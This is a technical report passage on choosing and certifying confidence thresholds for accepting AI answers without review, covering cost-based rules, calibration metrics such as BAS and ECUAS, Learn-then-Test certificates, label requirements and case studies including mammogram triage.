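A tolerance limits the error rate but leaves out the cost of having a person check the other answers. The cost view, which goes back to Chow's rule for rejecting characters, puts both on one scale. Suppose that an accepted error costs L, a review costs c and an accepted correct answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Accepting is at least as good as reviewing when this is no more than c, which gives:

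accept if p ≥ 1 − c/L

If a review costs c = £5 and an error costs L = £100, the system should accept answers with a confidence of at least 1 − c/L = 0.95. This threshold is correct only if the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gets a share e of cases wrong, the expected cost of a review rises to c + eL, and the threshold falls to 1 − c/L − e. For a reviewer who is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold is 0.93.

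Calibrated scores are most valuable when the cost of an error varies between answers. Suppose an answer has a confidence of 0.93 and a perfect reviewer costs £5. If an error would cost £50, the threshold is 0.90 and the system should accept the answer. If an error would cost £200, the threshold is 0.975 and the answer should go to the reviewer. With a calibrated score, the system can calculate these thresholds from the costs alone, whereas a score that only ranks answers would need labelled data to set a threshold for each level of cost.

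When the costs are the same for every case, labelled data are enough. The average cost per answer is:

cost = coverage × selective risk × L + (1 − coverage) × c

The table applies this formula to the 1,000 daily answers from the start of the report, with reviews at £5 each.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Cost if an error costs £100 | Cost if an error costs £20 | Cost if an error costs £10 |
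|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept none | 0 | 0 | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| 0.95 | 150 | 3 | £4,550 | £4,310 | £4,280 |
| 0.85 | 400 | 40 | £7,000 | £3,800 | £3,400 |
| 0.75 | 500 | 70 | £9,500 | £3,900 | £3,200 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 300 | £30,000 | £6,000 | £3,000 |

The cheapest of these thresholds is 0.95 if an error costs £100, 0.85 if it costs £20 and zero if it costs £10. For £20 errors, the rule for calibrated scores gives a threshold of 1 − 5/20 = 0.75, which costs £100 a day more than 0.85 because these invented scores are overconfident. An answer is worth accepting only if its chance of being wrong is at most 25%, but 30 of the 100 answers scored between 0.75 and 0.85 are wrong.

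### The Behavioral Alignment Score

When the users' costs are unknown, one solution is to average over many possible costs, as Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, do with their Behavioral Alignment Score. They imagine users who each have a threshold t between 0 and 1 and accept an answer if its stated confidence s is at least t. For each user:

- an accepted correct answer is worth 1
- an accepted wrong answer is worth −t/(1 − t)
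- an answer the user does not accept is worth 0

The penalty for an error is set so that t is the right threshold for that user. At t = 0.9, an error cancels out nine correct answers, so accepting an answer is worthwhile only if it has at least a 90% chance of being correct.

The score for an answer is its average value over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. Only users with t below s accept the answer, so the average is an integral from 0 to s:

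score if correct = s

score if wrong = s + ln(1 − s)

The BAS is the mean of these scores over all answers. Its maximum is 1, accepting no answers gives 0, and it has no minimum.

| Stated confidence | Score if correct | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | −8.21 |

If the true chance of being correct is p, the expected score for stating confidence s is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s = p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected score. With p = 0.8, the expected score is 0.48 for stating 0.8, 0.42 for stating 0.6 and only 0.07 for stating 0.99.

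Wu and colleagues asked 12 language models to answer factual questions (SimpleQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics problems (AIME), and to state their confidence. Every model's BAS was positive on MedQA, ranging from 0.39 to 0.76, and negative on SimpleQA. A negative BAS means that, averaged over users, relying on the stated confidence was worse than never accepting an answer. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

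Two models on SimpleQA show how BAS can differ from the standard metrics:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |

The two are almost equal on ECE and AURC. Llama's BAS is much worse because more of its wrong answers had a confidence very close to 1. The size of the difference depends partly on where confidence is capped. Wu and colleagues capped it at 0.9999 because ln(1 − s) falls without bound as s approaches 1. Raising the cap to 0.999999 would lower the score of an error made with full confidence from −8.2 to −12.8.

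Recalibrating with isotonic regression, fitted on 1,000 other questions, raised Llama's BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to 0.02. Most of this gain requires few labels, since gpt-oss-120b did about as well with 50 labelled answers as with 1,000, although it did worse with 25 or fewer. But Llama would also score 0.02 by stating a constant confidence equal to its accuracy, since 0.194 + 0.806 × ln(0.806) = 0.02. For GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Grok-3 Mini, the same calculation comes within 0.01 of their recalibrated scores. Recalibration therefore removed the penalty for overconfidence, but the resulting confidence scores were hardly more useful for sorting answers than a constant.

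BAS also depends on the assumed mix of users. Weighting all thresholds equally assumes that half of users have t below 0.5, and for them the penalty for an accepted error is smaller than the gain from a correct answer. Wu and colleagues offer versions with more weight on high thresholds. For the three models they compared this way, these versions lowered the scores but did not change the models' order on any of the three tests.

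### The ECUAS family

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, start from costs instead of rewards. An accepted error costs 1, an accepted correct answer costs 0 and a review costs γ, which is the ratio c/L from the expected-cost rule. The user accepts an answer when its stated chance of error, 1 − s, is at most γ. Averaging the cost over all values of γ from 0 to 1, with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹, gives a family of metrics in which lower is better. For tasks with a very large number of possible answers, the costs are:

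| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 1 − s | (1 − s) − ln(1 − s) |
| n = 1 | (1 − s)² | 1 + s² |
| any n above 0 | (1 − s)ⁿ⁺¹ | (1 − s)ⁿ⁺¹ + ((n + 1)/n) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) |

The number n determines which users count most. At n = 0, the metric gives the most weight to users for whom a review costs very little compared with an error, so it penalizes confident errors heavily. At n = 1, it weights all review costs equally. As n grows, the weight shifts to users for whom a review costs almost as much as an error. These users accept nearly every answer, so the metric approaches the ordinary error rate. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

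The formulas show that ECUAS₀ equals 1 − BAS, so the two papers present equivalent measures, derived in different ways. ECUAS₁ equals the error rate plus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one).

Estienne and colleagues compared three estimators on 455 questions from TriviaQA, and checked by hand whether each answer was correct. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how much the choice of metric can matter:

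| Estimator | AUROC (higher is better) | ECE | AURC | ECUAS₀ | ECUAS₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.855 | 0.066 | 0.015 | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| Probability of "True" when asked to check the answer | 0.813 | 0.053 | 0.031 | 0.449 | 0.117 |
| Stated confidence | 0.743 | 0.049 | 0.016 | 0.503 | 0.113 |

ECUAS₀ ranks the estimators in the same order as AUROC, while ECE and ECUAS₁ rank them in the reverse order. However, the ECUAS₁ values are close together, and the stated-confidence prompt also produced slightly more correct answers. The model made fewer than 30 errors in total, so a few very confident errors could account for most of the differences in ECUAS₀.

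For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ECUAS₀ and AUROC also ranked two estimators differently. The probability of "True" had a higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.881 against 0.853) but a worse ECUAS₀ (0.573 against 0.462). The AURCs of all three estimators were between 0.024 and 0.026, while their ECUAS₀ values ranged from 0.272 to 0.573. Such differences come from the numerical values of the scores, which a user could correct with labelled data, so they are a poor reason to reject an estimator that the user intends to recalibrate.

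Estienne and colleagues consider it a major flaw that AURC does not change when scores are rescaled, because scores that do not match the chance of being right are hard to interpret. They acknowledge that their metrics may not suit users who will set the threshold from data and do not need interpretable scores. Many deployments where safe yield is useful have such users. They can compare estimators by expected cost at each estimator's best threshold, as in the table of daily costs, and the result does not depend on calibration.

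### A limit on risk or the lowest expected cost

A risk limit and an expected-cost rule can favour different estimators, even when the risk tolerance equals the ratio of review cost to error cost. Of the earlier estimators A and B, B is better at a risk tolerance of 30%, with a yield of 71.4% against A's 38.5%. If instead a review costs 30% as much as an error, A is better. Its best policy is to accept only the top 20% of answers, all of which are correct, and review the rest, at an average cost of 0.24 errors per answer. B's best policy is to accept 70% of answers, of which 28.6% are wrong, and review the rest, at an average cost of 0.29. A has the lower expected cost until a review costs 40% as much as an error.

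The difference arises because a risk limit applies to the average of the accepted answers, while the cost rule applies to each one. To reach its yield of 38.5%, A must add answers that are wrong 62.5% of the time to its perfect top group. The top group keeps the average within the limit, but when a review costs 30% as much as an error, accepting each added answer has a higher expected cost than reviewing it. Maximising the yield still counts each of these answers as a gain.

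Expected cost avoids this and accounts for the reviewers' work. It can also weight errors by how much harm they do. However, someone has to put a price on each error, which may be impossible to do credibly when the harm is a missed cancer or a wrongful refusal of benefits. The people who save money on reviews are often not the people who suffer from the errors. Expected cost also doesn't limit the error rate. When an error costs £10 in the table of daily costs, the cheapest policy is to accept every answer, including 300 wrong ones each day.

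A risk limit is easier to write into a contract, needs no prices and protects users from this outcome. It is the better basis for choosing an estimator when a regulator or customer has set the limit, or when nobody can agree on the costs. If the costs are known, a team can use them together with the limit by choosing the cheapest threshold that meets it. With errors at £10 each and a limit of 10%, that threshold is 0.85. It costs £400 a day more than accepting every answer but lets through 40 wrong answers instead of 300.

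## Certifying an acceptance threshold from labelled data

The metrics so far describe answers already labelled right or wrong. Before a system accepts answers without review, its users need some assurance about answers that nobody will check. Certification provides this by replacing the measured error rate at each threshold with a cautious upper bound. If this bound exceeds the tolerance at every threshold, the certified yield is zero.

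### Why a plug-in threshold tends to fail

A plug-in threshold is the most permissive threshold whose measured error on the labelled data is at most τ. For example, in one experiment Luo and colleagues take the lowest threshold at which at least 75% of the accepted validation answers are correct, then apply it to the test set.

The measured error rate at such a threshold is right at the limit, so a little bad luck in the sample means the true rate is above it. Searching for the most permissive threshold that passes makes the problem worse, because the measured error at each threshold is partly chance and the search favours thresholds where the sample happened to contain few errors.

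Suppose a score is useless and 25% of answers are wrong at every threshold, so no threshold meets a 20% error tolerance. A threshold that accepts 20 labelled answers still has a 41% chance of showing an error rate of 20% or less. The chance falls to 26% with 50 accepted answers and 15% with 100. A search over all three thresholds finds one that looks safe at least 41% of the time, and adding more candidates can only raise that figure. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) found that plug-in thresholds exceeded a 20% tolerance about half the time on medical image questions.

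### From candidate thresholds to a certificate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate, the hypothesis to reject is that the true selective risk is above τ. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds without looking at the labels.
2. At each candidate, count the accepted labelled answers (n) and the wrong ones among them (k).
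3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, allowing for the number of candidates.
4. Keep the candidates whose bound is at most τ, and deploy the one that accepts the most answers. If there are none, accept nothing.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes has a true error rate of at most τ. The user chooses δ, often 5%. Because the guarantee covers all the passing thresholds together, the user can pick any of them after seeing the results.

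For answers that are either right or wrong, the natural choice is the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the error rate u at which a sample of n answers would contain k or fewer errors with probability exactly δ:

P(at most k errors in n answers, if the error rate is u) = δ

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent test that avoids solving for u. A threshold passes exactly when the probability of k or fewer errors, at an error rate of τ, is at most δ. For example, with 100 accepted answers and a 20% tolerance, a single threshold can pass with 13 errors, where this probability is 4.7%, but not with 14, where it is 8.0%.

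The Bentkus bound also works for graded errors, with losses anywhere between 0 and 1. Its test multiplies the binomial probability by e, about 2.72, before comparing it with δ, so it is slightly stricter than the exact test when answers are simply right or wrong. The Hoeffding bound is simpler still:

upper bound = k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

It is never tighter than the exact bound, and it is much looser when errors are rare, because its margin does not shrink with the error rate.

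### Correcting for many thresholds or testing in order

When each of 100 thresholds has its own 95% bound, the confidence that all the bounds hold at once can be below 95%. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error probability δ by the number of candidates, so with δ = 5%, each of 100 thresholds must pass at a level of 0.05%. This works for any order of the candidates and any dependence between their results. But neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers, so the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

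Fixed-sequence testing uses the full δ at every threshold. It starts with the strictest candidate, moves to looser ones and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The order must be fixed before anyone sees the labels.

The table applies both methods to the invented system that answers 1,000 questions, with an extra threshold at 0.90. There are four candidate thresholds, so the Bonferroni correction uses δ/4.

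| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Measured error | 95% bound | Bound with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 3 | 2% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 15 | 6% | 9.1% | 10.3% |
| 0.85 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| 0.75 | 500 | 70 | 14% | 16.8% | 17.8% |

At a 10% tolerance, the plug-in threshold is 0.85, with a yield of 40%. Fixed-sequence testing certifies 0.95 and 0.90 but stops at 0.85, so its certified yield is 25%. The Bonferroni correction gives a certified yield of only 15%.

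Fixed-sequence testing is weak at the strictest thresholds because they accept few answers. At a 10% tolerance, a threshold that accepts fewer than 29 answers can't pass even if they are all correct. If the first candidate accepts 29 and one is wrong, the procedure stops and certifies nothing, even if looser thresholds would have passed easily. Bonferroni would still test those thresholds. One remedy is to start at a threshold that accepts considerably more answers than the minimum. Another is to start at several thresholds and divide δ among them.

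Splitting the labels avoids both the correction and the fixed order. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves a guarantee for choosing a threshold on one part of the data and testing it on another. The test can use the full δ because there is only one candidate threshold, but it has fewer labels to work with.

Trying several estimators on the same labels adds more tests, so the correction has to count every combination of estimator and threshold. *ShiftGuard* counted 315 rules, from five scores, 21 thresholds for each and three sizes of labelled sample. To be certified at a 5% target, a rule then needs at least 171 accepted images, even if it makes no errors on them. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scores could not be certified at this target. With 1,000, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and was wrong on 2.05% of them. Certified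 thresholds usually have error rates well below the target, because the bound has to allow for an unlucky labelled sample.

### Methods that control an expected loss

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method with a different guarantee, which keeps the expected loss at or below a target. This expectation averages over possible labelled samples as well as future cases, so an average error rate of 10% could mean 2% for half of the samples and 18% for the other half. A team that labels one sample and deploys one threshold may prefer a guarantee that holds for 95% of samples.

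The standard method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The generalised risk behind the AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all answers, meets this condition because raising the threshold can remove accepted errors but never add any. Selective risk can rise, because a stricter threshold may remove correct answers and keep the wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the standard method can fail by almost any amount when the loss can rise.

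*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) applies conformal risk control to mathematics problems that a model must solve within a fixed number of tokens. For n labelled problems and a target α, the rule permits at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 wrong submissions in the labelled data. With 500 problems and a target of 6.5%, the limit is 31 wrong submissions.

On one difficult benchmark, Qwen3-8B submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of all problems, within the 6.5% risk target. It submitted correct answers to about 16.6%, so roughly a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong. Chen and Li state clearly that the target controls wrong submissions as a share of all problems, not the error rate among submitted answers.

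Several recent methods extend expected-loss guarantees to selective risk. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, adds a correction that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one labelled answer is removed. The correction is small if the running error rate crosses the tolerance at one clear point, and large if it stays close to the tolerance. *LEC* (2025) is less conservative because it replaces the upper bound with a constraint on expected errors and acceptances. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proves guarantees for finite samples, again averaged over the labelled data. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) relies on a large-sample result, so its guarantee is only approximate with a few hundred labels.

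| Method | Quantity it limits | Form of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Learn then Test | Errors as a share of accepted answers | Holds for at least 1 − δ of labelled samples |
| Standard conformal risk control | Accepted errors as a share of all answers | Holds on average over labelled samples |
| Conformal risk control with a stability correction | Errors as a share of accepted answers | Holds on average over labelled samples |

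### How many labels a certificate needs

The best possible result is no errors among the n accepted answers. If the true error rate were τ, this would happen with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ, so the threshold passes when:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − τ)

The table gives the smallest n at 95% confidence.

| Tolerance | One threshold, no errors | One threshold, one error | Bonferroni over 100 thresholds, no errors |
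|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 757 |

Testing 100 thresholds instead of one multiplies the minimum number of labelled examples by only about 2.5, while tightening the error tolerance from 20% to 1% multiplies it by more than 20.

These are numbers of accepted answers, and dividing them by the coverage gives the number of labelled answers needed. A threshold that accepts 15% of answers needs about 149/0.15, or 993, labelled answers to pass at a 5% tolerance with the correction for 100 thresholds. One that accepts 60% needs about 248. Certifying an estimator that is safe only for a small group of answers therefore takes many labelled answers, even if every answer in that group is correct.

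The 30-answer minimum that protects the safe yield from chance results may have no effect on a certified yield. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the Bentkus bound with a correction for 100 thresholds. At a 20% tolerance, this requires at least 39 accepted answers, even if none of them is wrong.

The figures for no errors are minimums, and a realistic plan needs more. Even if only 1% of the accepted answers are truly wrong, the chance of seeing none in 59 is 55%, and the chance of seeing none in 149 is 22%. Priye and colleagues calculate how many accepted answers give an 80% chance of a certificate, for a 10% tolerance and a 5% overall chance of a false one:

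| Groups that need a certificate | True error rate | Accepted answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The gap between the true error rate and the tolerance matters far more than the number of groups. A team with 500 labels is therefore unlikely to certify a threshold whose true error rate is just below the tolerance. It will usually need a stricter threshold with a lower error rate, which favours an estimator with very few errors at the top of its ranking.

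### COIN and CIC

Two recent methods apply these ideas to language models that answer questions. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper bound on the error rate at each uncertainty threshold, then chooses the loosest threshold such that the bounds there and at all stricter thresholds are within the tolerance. This is fixed-sequence testing, so it needs no Bonferroni correction. Taken literally, the rule would never accept anything, because the sequence would stop immediately. If a threshold accepts only one answer, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.95 even when that answer is correct. A working version must start at a threshold that accepts enough answers, chosen without using the labels.

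Wang and colleagues tested COIN on multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA) and general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They repeated each experiment on 100 random splits into labelled and test data. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA at a 15% tolerance, the average test error was 12.6% with half the data in the labelled set and 10.2% with a tenth, because having fewer labels made the bound wider and the threshold stricter.

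On CommonsenseQA at the same tolerance, COIN kept 85% of this model's correct answers. An earlier method called conformal alignment, which trains a separate predictor of correctness, kept 49%.

The Hoeffding bound can't certify a looser threshold than the exact bound on the same data, but one of COIN's results seems to contradict this. For Vicuna-13B at a 25% tolerance, COIN reportedly kept 92% of correct answers with the Hoeffding bound, 13 percentage points more than with the exact bound. The scoring probably explains the difference, because it counts a split as zero if its test error exceeds the tolerance. The exact bound allows error rates closer to the tolerance, so more of its splits exceed it by chance.

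Dong and Shinnou (2026) present a similar method, CIC, in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They tested it on the same two datasets with seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten samples per question. At a 5% tolerance on CommonsenseQA, the Hoeffding version found no threshold in any of 100 splits for four of the seven models. This is unsurprising because, even with no errors, that version needs 600 accepted answers at 95% confidence, while the exact bound needs 59. For Llama 3.1 8B, the exact bound always found a threshold and accepted 39% of answers on average. At a 10% tolerance, the exact version accepted 61% and the Hoeffding version accepted 55%.

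CIC's published guarantee does not cover its algorithm. The proof applies to K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at δ/K, but the algorithm tests every observed score at the full δ and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method has to stop at the first failure. In most of their experiments, the average test error still stayed below the tolerance.

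Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at a 5% tolerance was an exception. The exact bound found no threshold in 86 of the 100 splits, and the average test error in the other 14 was 5.5%. The mismatch may have contributed, but even a valid method can produce this result. A 95% guarantee permits about five unsafe thresholds per 100 splits, counting the splits that yield no threshold. If only 14 splits yield one, five unsafe thresholds would be more than a third of those a user would deploy.

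### Choosing the independent unit

The binomial bound assumes that the labelled answers are independent. But answers about the same scan or patient often share a cause of error, such as a blurred image or a rare condition, and so do different models' answers to the same question.

Suppose a threshold accepts 60 answers, five for each of 12 patients, and all are correct. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on the error rate. If all the answers about a patient were right or wrong together, there would be only 12 independent observations, and the bound would be 22%. Real answers are less strongly correlated, so the appropriate bound usually lies between these figures. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that treating five models' answers to each question as independent more than quadrupled the coverage that appeared certifiable for one probe.

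The right unit depends on what will be new after deployment. If the system will answer new questions about images already in the labelled set, the unit can be the question. If it will receive new images, the unit should be the image, or the patient if several images come from each patient. Labelled and test data should be split by the same unit, or the test will not reveal the problem.

Changing the unit can also change the quantity that the certificate limits. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compute each question's share of accepted answers that are wrong, then average over questions. Suppose one question has five accepted answers, one of them wrong, and another has only one, which is wrong. The average is (20% + 100%)/2 = 60%, but the error rate over all six answers is 33%. A certificate should state which of these rates it limits.

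### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate limits an average but guarantees nothing about any single answer. As with estimator A, the average can meet the tolerance even when most answers in a lower-ranked group are wrong. The certificate therefore gives little protection to a patient whose answer falls in that group.

A system can meet its overall error tolerance and still be unsafe for a subgroup. Suppose 90% of accepted answers concern adults and 5% of those are wrong, while the other 10% concern children and half of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 9.5%, which meets a 10% tolerance despite the high error rate for children. Certifying each group separately would reveal this, but it requires enough labels from each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) deals with small groups by arranging them in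 a hierarchy. As Priye and colleagues describe it, the method falls back on a larger group when a smaller one can't be certified.

Priye and colleagues study how to merge groups to certify more answers with a given number of groups. In simulations where the true error rates were known, the best merging increased certified coverage by an average of 16 percentage points compared with groups of balanced size. When they estimated the error rates from limited data, the gain fell to 0.5 points because the search selected groupings that looked good by chance, a problem that also affects plug-in thresholds. Choosing among candidate groupings on separate data gave a gain of 6 points.

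Mistakes in the labels also carry over to the certificate. CIC counts a free-text answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.6, and COIN uses 0.7. Two sentences can be similar and still give different dates or doses. If wrong answers that pass such a check make up 2% of accepted answers, a certified error limit of 5% supports only a 7% limit on the true error rate.

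The guarantee applies to future answers only if they resemble the labelled ones. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or an updated model can invalidate it, and the team then has to label new data and certify again.

Even a shift towards easier questions can break some guarantees, as an example from Chen and Li shows. Suppose a score equals the true chance of being correct and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 accepts 20% of answers, and accepted errors make up 2% of all answers. If easier questions spread the scores evenly between 0.5 and 1, the same threshold accepts 40% of answers, and accepted errors double to 4% of all answers. The error rate among accepted answers is 10% in both cases, so a limit on selective risk would still hold. This depends on each score still equaling the true chance of being correct after the shift, which a team can check only by labelling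 some of the new answers.

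## Where the metrics disagree and where they agree

On the SLAKE medical images, InternalInspector had a higher AUROC than P(True) but a lower yield. Two commercial products for reading mammograms show a similar reversal. In studies of photographs, arithmetic problems and general image questions, however, the metrics usually favour the same estimator. Most of the disagreements involve either a small difference in AUROC or a difference in a part of the ranking that the system does not use.

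### Ruling out cancer on mammograms

*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two products that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for detecting breast cancer. Each product gives a mammogram a risk score between 0 and 1. The test set had 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 with cancer and 600 without. Product 1 had an AUROC of 0.928 and Product 2 had 0.882.

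These AUROCs measure how well risk scores separate mammograms with cancer from those without. If "no cancer" is the only answer a system can give without a radiologist, they also measure how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, because that answer is correct only for cancer-free mammograms and a lower risk score means higher confidence.

In Kim and colleagues' method, the user sets two reliability targets, which divide the scores into three zones:

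- The rule-in safe zone contains the high scores. It starts at the lowest threshold where enough of the mammograms at or above it show cancer to meet the rule-in target.
- The rule-out safe zone contains the low scores. It ends at the highest threshold where enough of the mammograms below it are cancer-free to meet the rule-out target.
- The gray zone lies between them, and a radiologist reads every mammogram in it.

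With both targets at 100%, Product 1 ruled out cancer in 167 cases and Product 2 in 290. These are safe yields of 16.7% and 29.0% at a tolerance of zero, so Product 2, which had the lower AUROC, would have saved radiologists 123 more readings. At targets below 95%, Product 1 did better.

The reversal at 100% may rest on very few cases. At that setting, the rule-out zone ends at the lowest score of any mammogram with cancer, so a single cancer determines each product's yield. Without that cancer in the sample, the zone would extend to the next-lowest-scoring one. Kim and colleagues resampled the 1,000 cases 2,000 times and give a 95% confidence interval of 87 to 150 for the difference. They warn that such intervals may not capture all the instability of thresholds that depend on a few extreme scores. Although some resamples omit the lowest-scoring cancer, none can include a cancer that scores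 lower than it.

A target of 100% also does not guarantee that a product will miss no future cancers. With 400 cancers in the sample, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.75% of future cancers from the same population would score below the lowest-scoring cancer in the sample. This limit, about seven missed in every 1,000 cancers, is the same for both products.

To summarise the work left for radiologists, Kim and colleagues propose the Gray Zone Area:

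Gray Zone Area = (share of cancer-free mammograms scoring above the rule-out zone) × (share of cancers scoring below the rule-in zone)

At the 100% setting, the first factor is 433/600 (0.72) for Product 1 and 310/600 (0.52) for Product 2. In a simulation, two models with the same AUROC of 0.960 had Gray Zone Areas of 0.709 and 0.344. Kim and colleagues chose these models to illustrate this difference, so the simulation shows that such differences are possible but not how common they are.

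The area multiplies two shares, so it can be a poor guide to workload. Suppose one product rules in 90% of cancers but rules out nothing, while another leaves 32% of each group in the gray zone. Both have an area of about 0.10. In a screening programme where few women have cancer, the first product sends nearly every mammogram to a radiologist and the second sends about a third.

Both products confidently ruled out cancer in the same 127 cases, Product 2 alone in another 163, and Product 1 alone in another 40. Kim and colleagues suggest running Product 2 first and then using Product 1 on the remaining cases. Together, the two could have ruled out cancer in 330 cases in this sample, but each would add its own risk of missing a cancer.

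### Gains among the least confident answers

AUROC can also rise without a change in yield. In their comparison of vision-language models, Seifi and colleagues tested a method that chooses the estimator by answer length, using token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. They then ran each model again, allowing it to reply "UNKNOWN", and marked the original answer as uncertain whenever it did. On average, this step raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79, but yield at a 20% tolerance stayed at 48%.

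The models replied "UNKNOWN" to between 4% and 13% of questions on average, depending on answer length, while the threshold already rejected about half. The system would therefore probably have rejected most of the newly marked answers anyway. The invented estimator B gained its AUROC in the same way.

Seifi and colleagues also report how often a fixed threshold leads to the right decision, either accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one. They set one threshold for each model and estimator, using up to 60 questions from each benchmark, and applied it to every benchmark. The extra step raised this figure from 72.1% to 74.6%. Accepting every answer would score 61%, the models' average accuracy. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as much as accepting a correct one, so this metric can improve when yield does not.

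How often a fixed threshold gives the right decision can also disagree with yield, because a threshold that works on one benchmark may fail on another. On short answers, P(True) had a higher AUROC than the "UNKNOWN" reply alone (0.69 against 0.61) and twice the yield (45% against 22%), but its fixed threshold gave the right decision less often (64.3% against 66.0%).

When a system accepts most answers, as in Ye and colleagues' study of software calls, the uncertain end of the ranking is the part that matters. The format of a call leaves the model little choice about many tokens. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. Ye and colleagues therefore computed a likelihood from only the tokens that carry meaning, such as function names and parameter values.

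The table gives averages over eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests of four types. It uses the version of PRR based on selective risk.

| Score | AUROC | PRR, all coverages | PRR, up to 50% rejected | PRR, up to 30% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the whole call | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood of the meaningful tokens | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
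| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Restricting the likelihood to meaningful tokens raised the average PRR at both rejection rates on all ten sets of requests in the study. The effect on AUROC was less consistent. When Ye and colleagues compared the two scores model by model, the median change was positive on four sets, negative on four and zero on two, and never larger than 0.017. They suggest that the restriction mainly improves the order of the most uncertain calls, which affects PRR at these rejection rates more than it affects AUROC.

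This is weak evidence of a disagreement between the metrics. The PRR gains were between 0.01 and 0.06, the ten sets overlap, and Ye and colleagues did not test the gains for significance. The contrast also depends on comparing average PRRs with median changes in AUROC. The average AUROC rose too, by 0.01 or 0.02 on nine of the ten sets.

The contrast is clearer for semantic entropy, which beat the whole-call likelihood at 30% rejection on all eight sets that contained only answerable requests but has a much lower PRR over all coverages. One likely reason is that the ten samples often amount to the same call, so semantic entropy cannot separate the most confident calls from one another. This matters much less to a team that executes 70% of all calls than to one that executes only the safest.

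### Agreement on photographs and arithmetic problems

*ShiftGuard* compares five scores for one image classifier, which labels the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The classifier got 708 of the 10,000 test images wrong, an accuracy of 92.9%. Two of the scores use its output probabilities. A third measures how far the classifier's internal representation of an image is from the average for the predicted class. The other two combine these signals.

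| Score | AUROC | Errors in the most confident half | Certified yield at 5%, 500 labels | Certified yield at 5%, 1,000 labels | Certified yield at 10%, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.923 | 8 | 80.4% | 84.8% | 93.7% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 80.6% | 84.8% | 94.0% |
| Probability and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 80.6% | 84.8% | 93.9% |
| Probability, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 67.7% | 80.6% | 93.8% |
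| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 0% | 62.0% | 89.3% |

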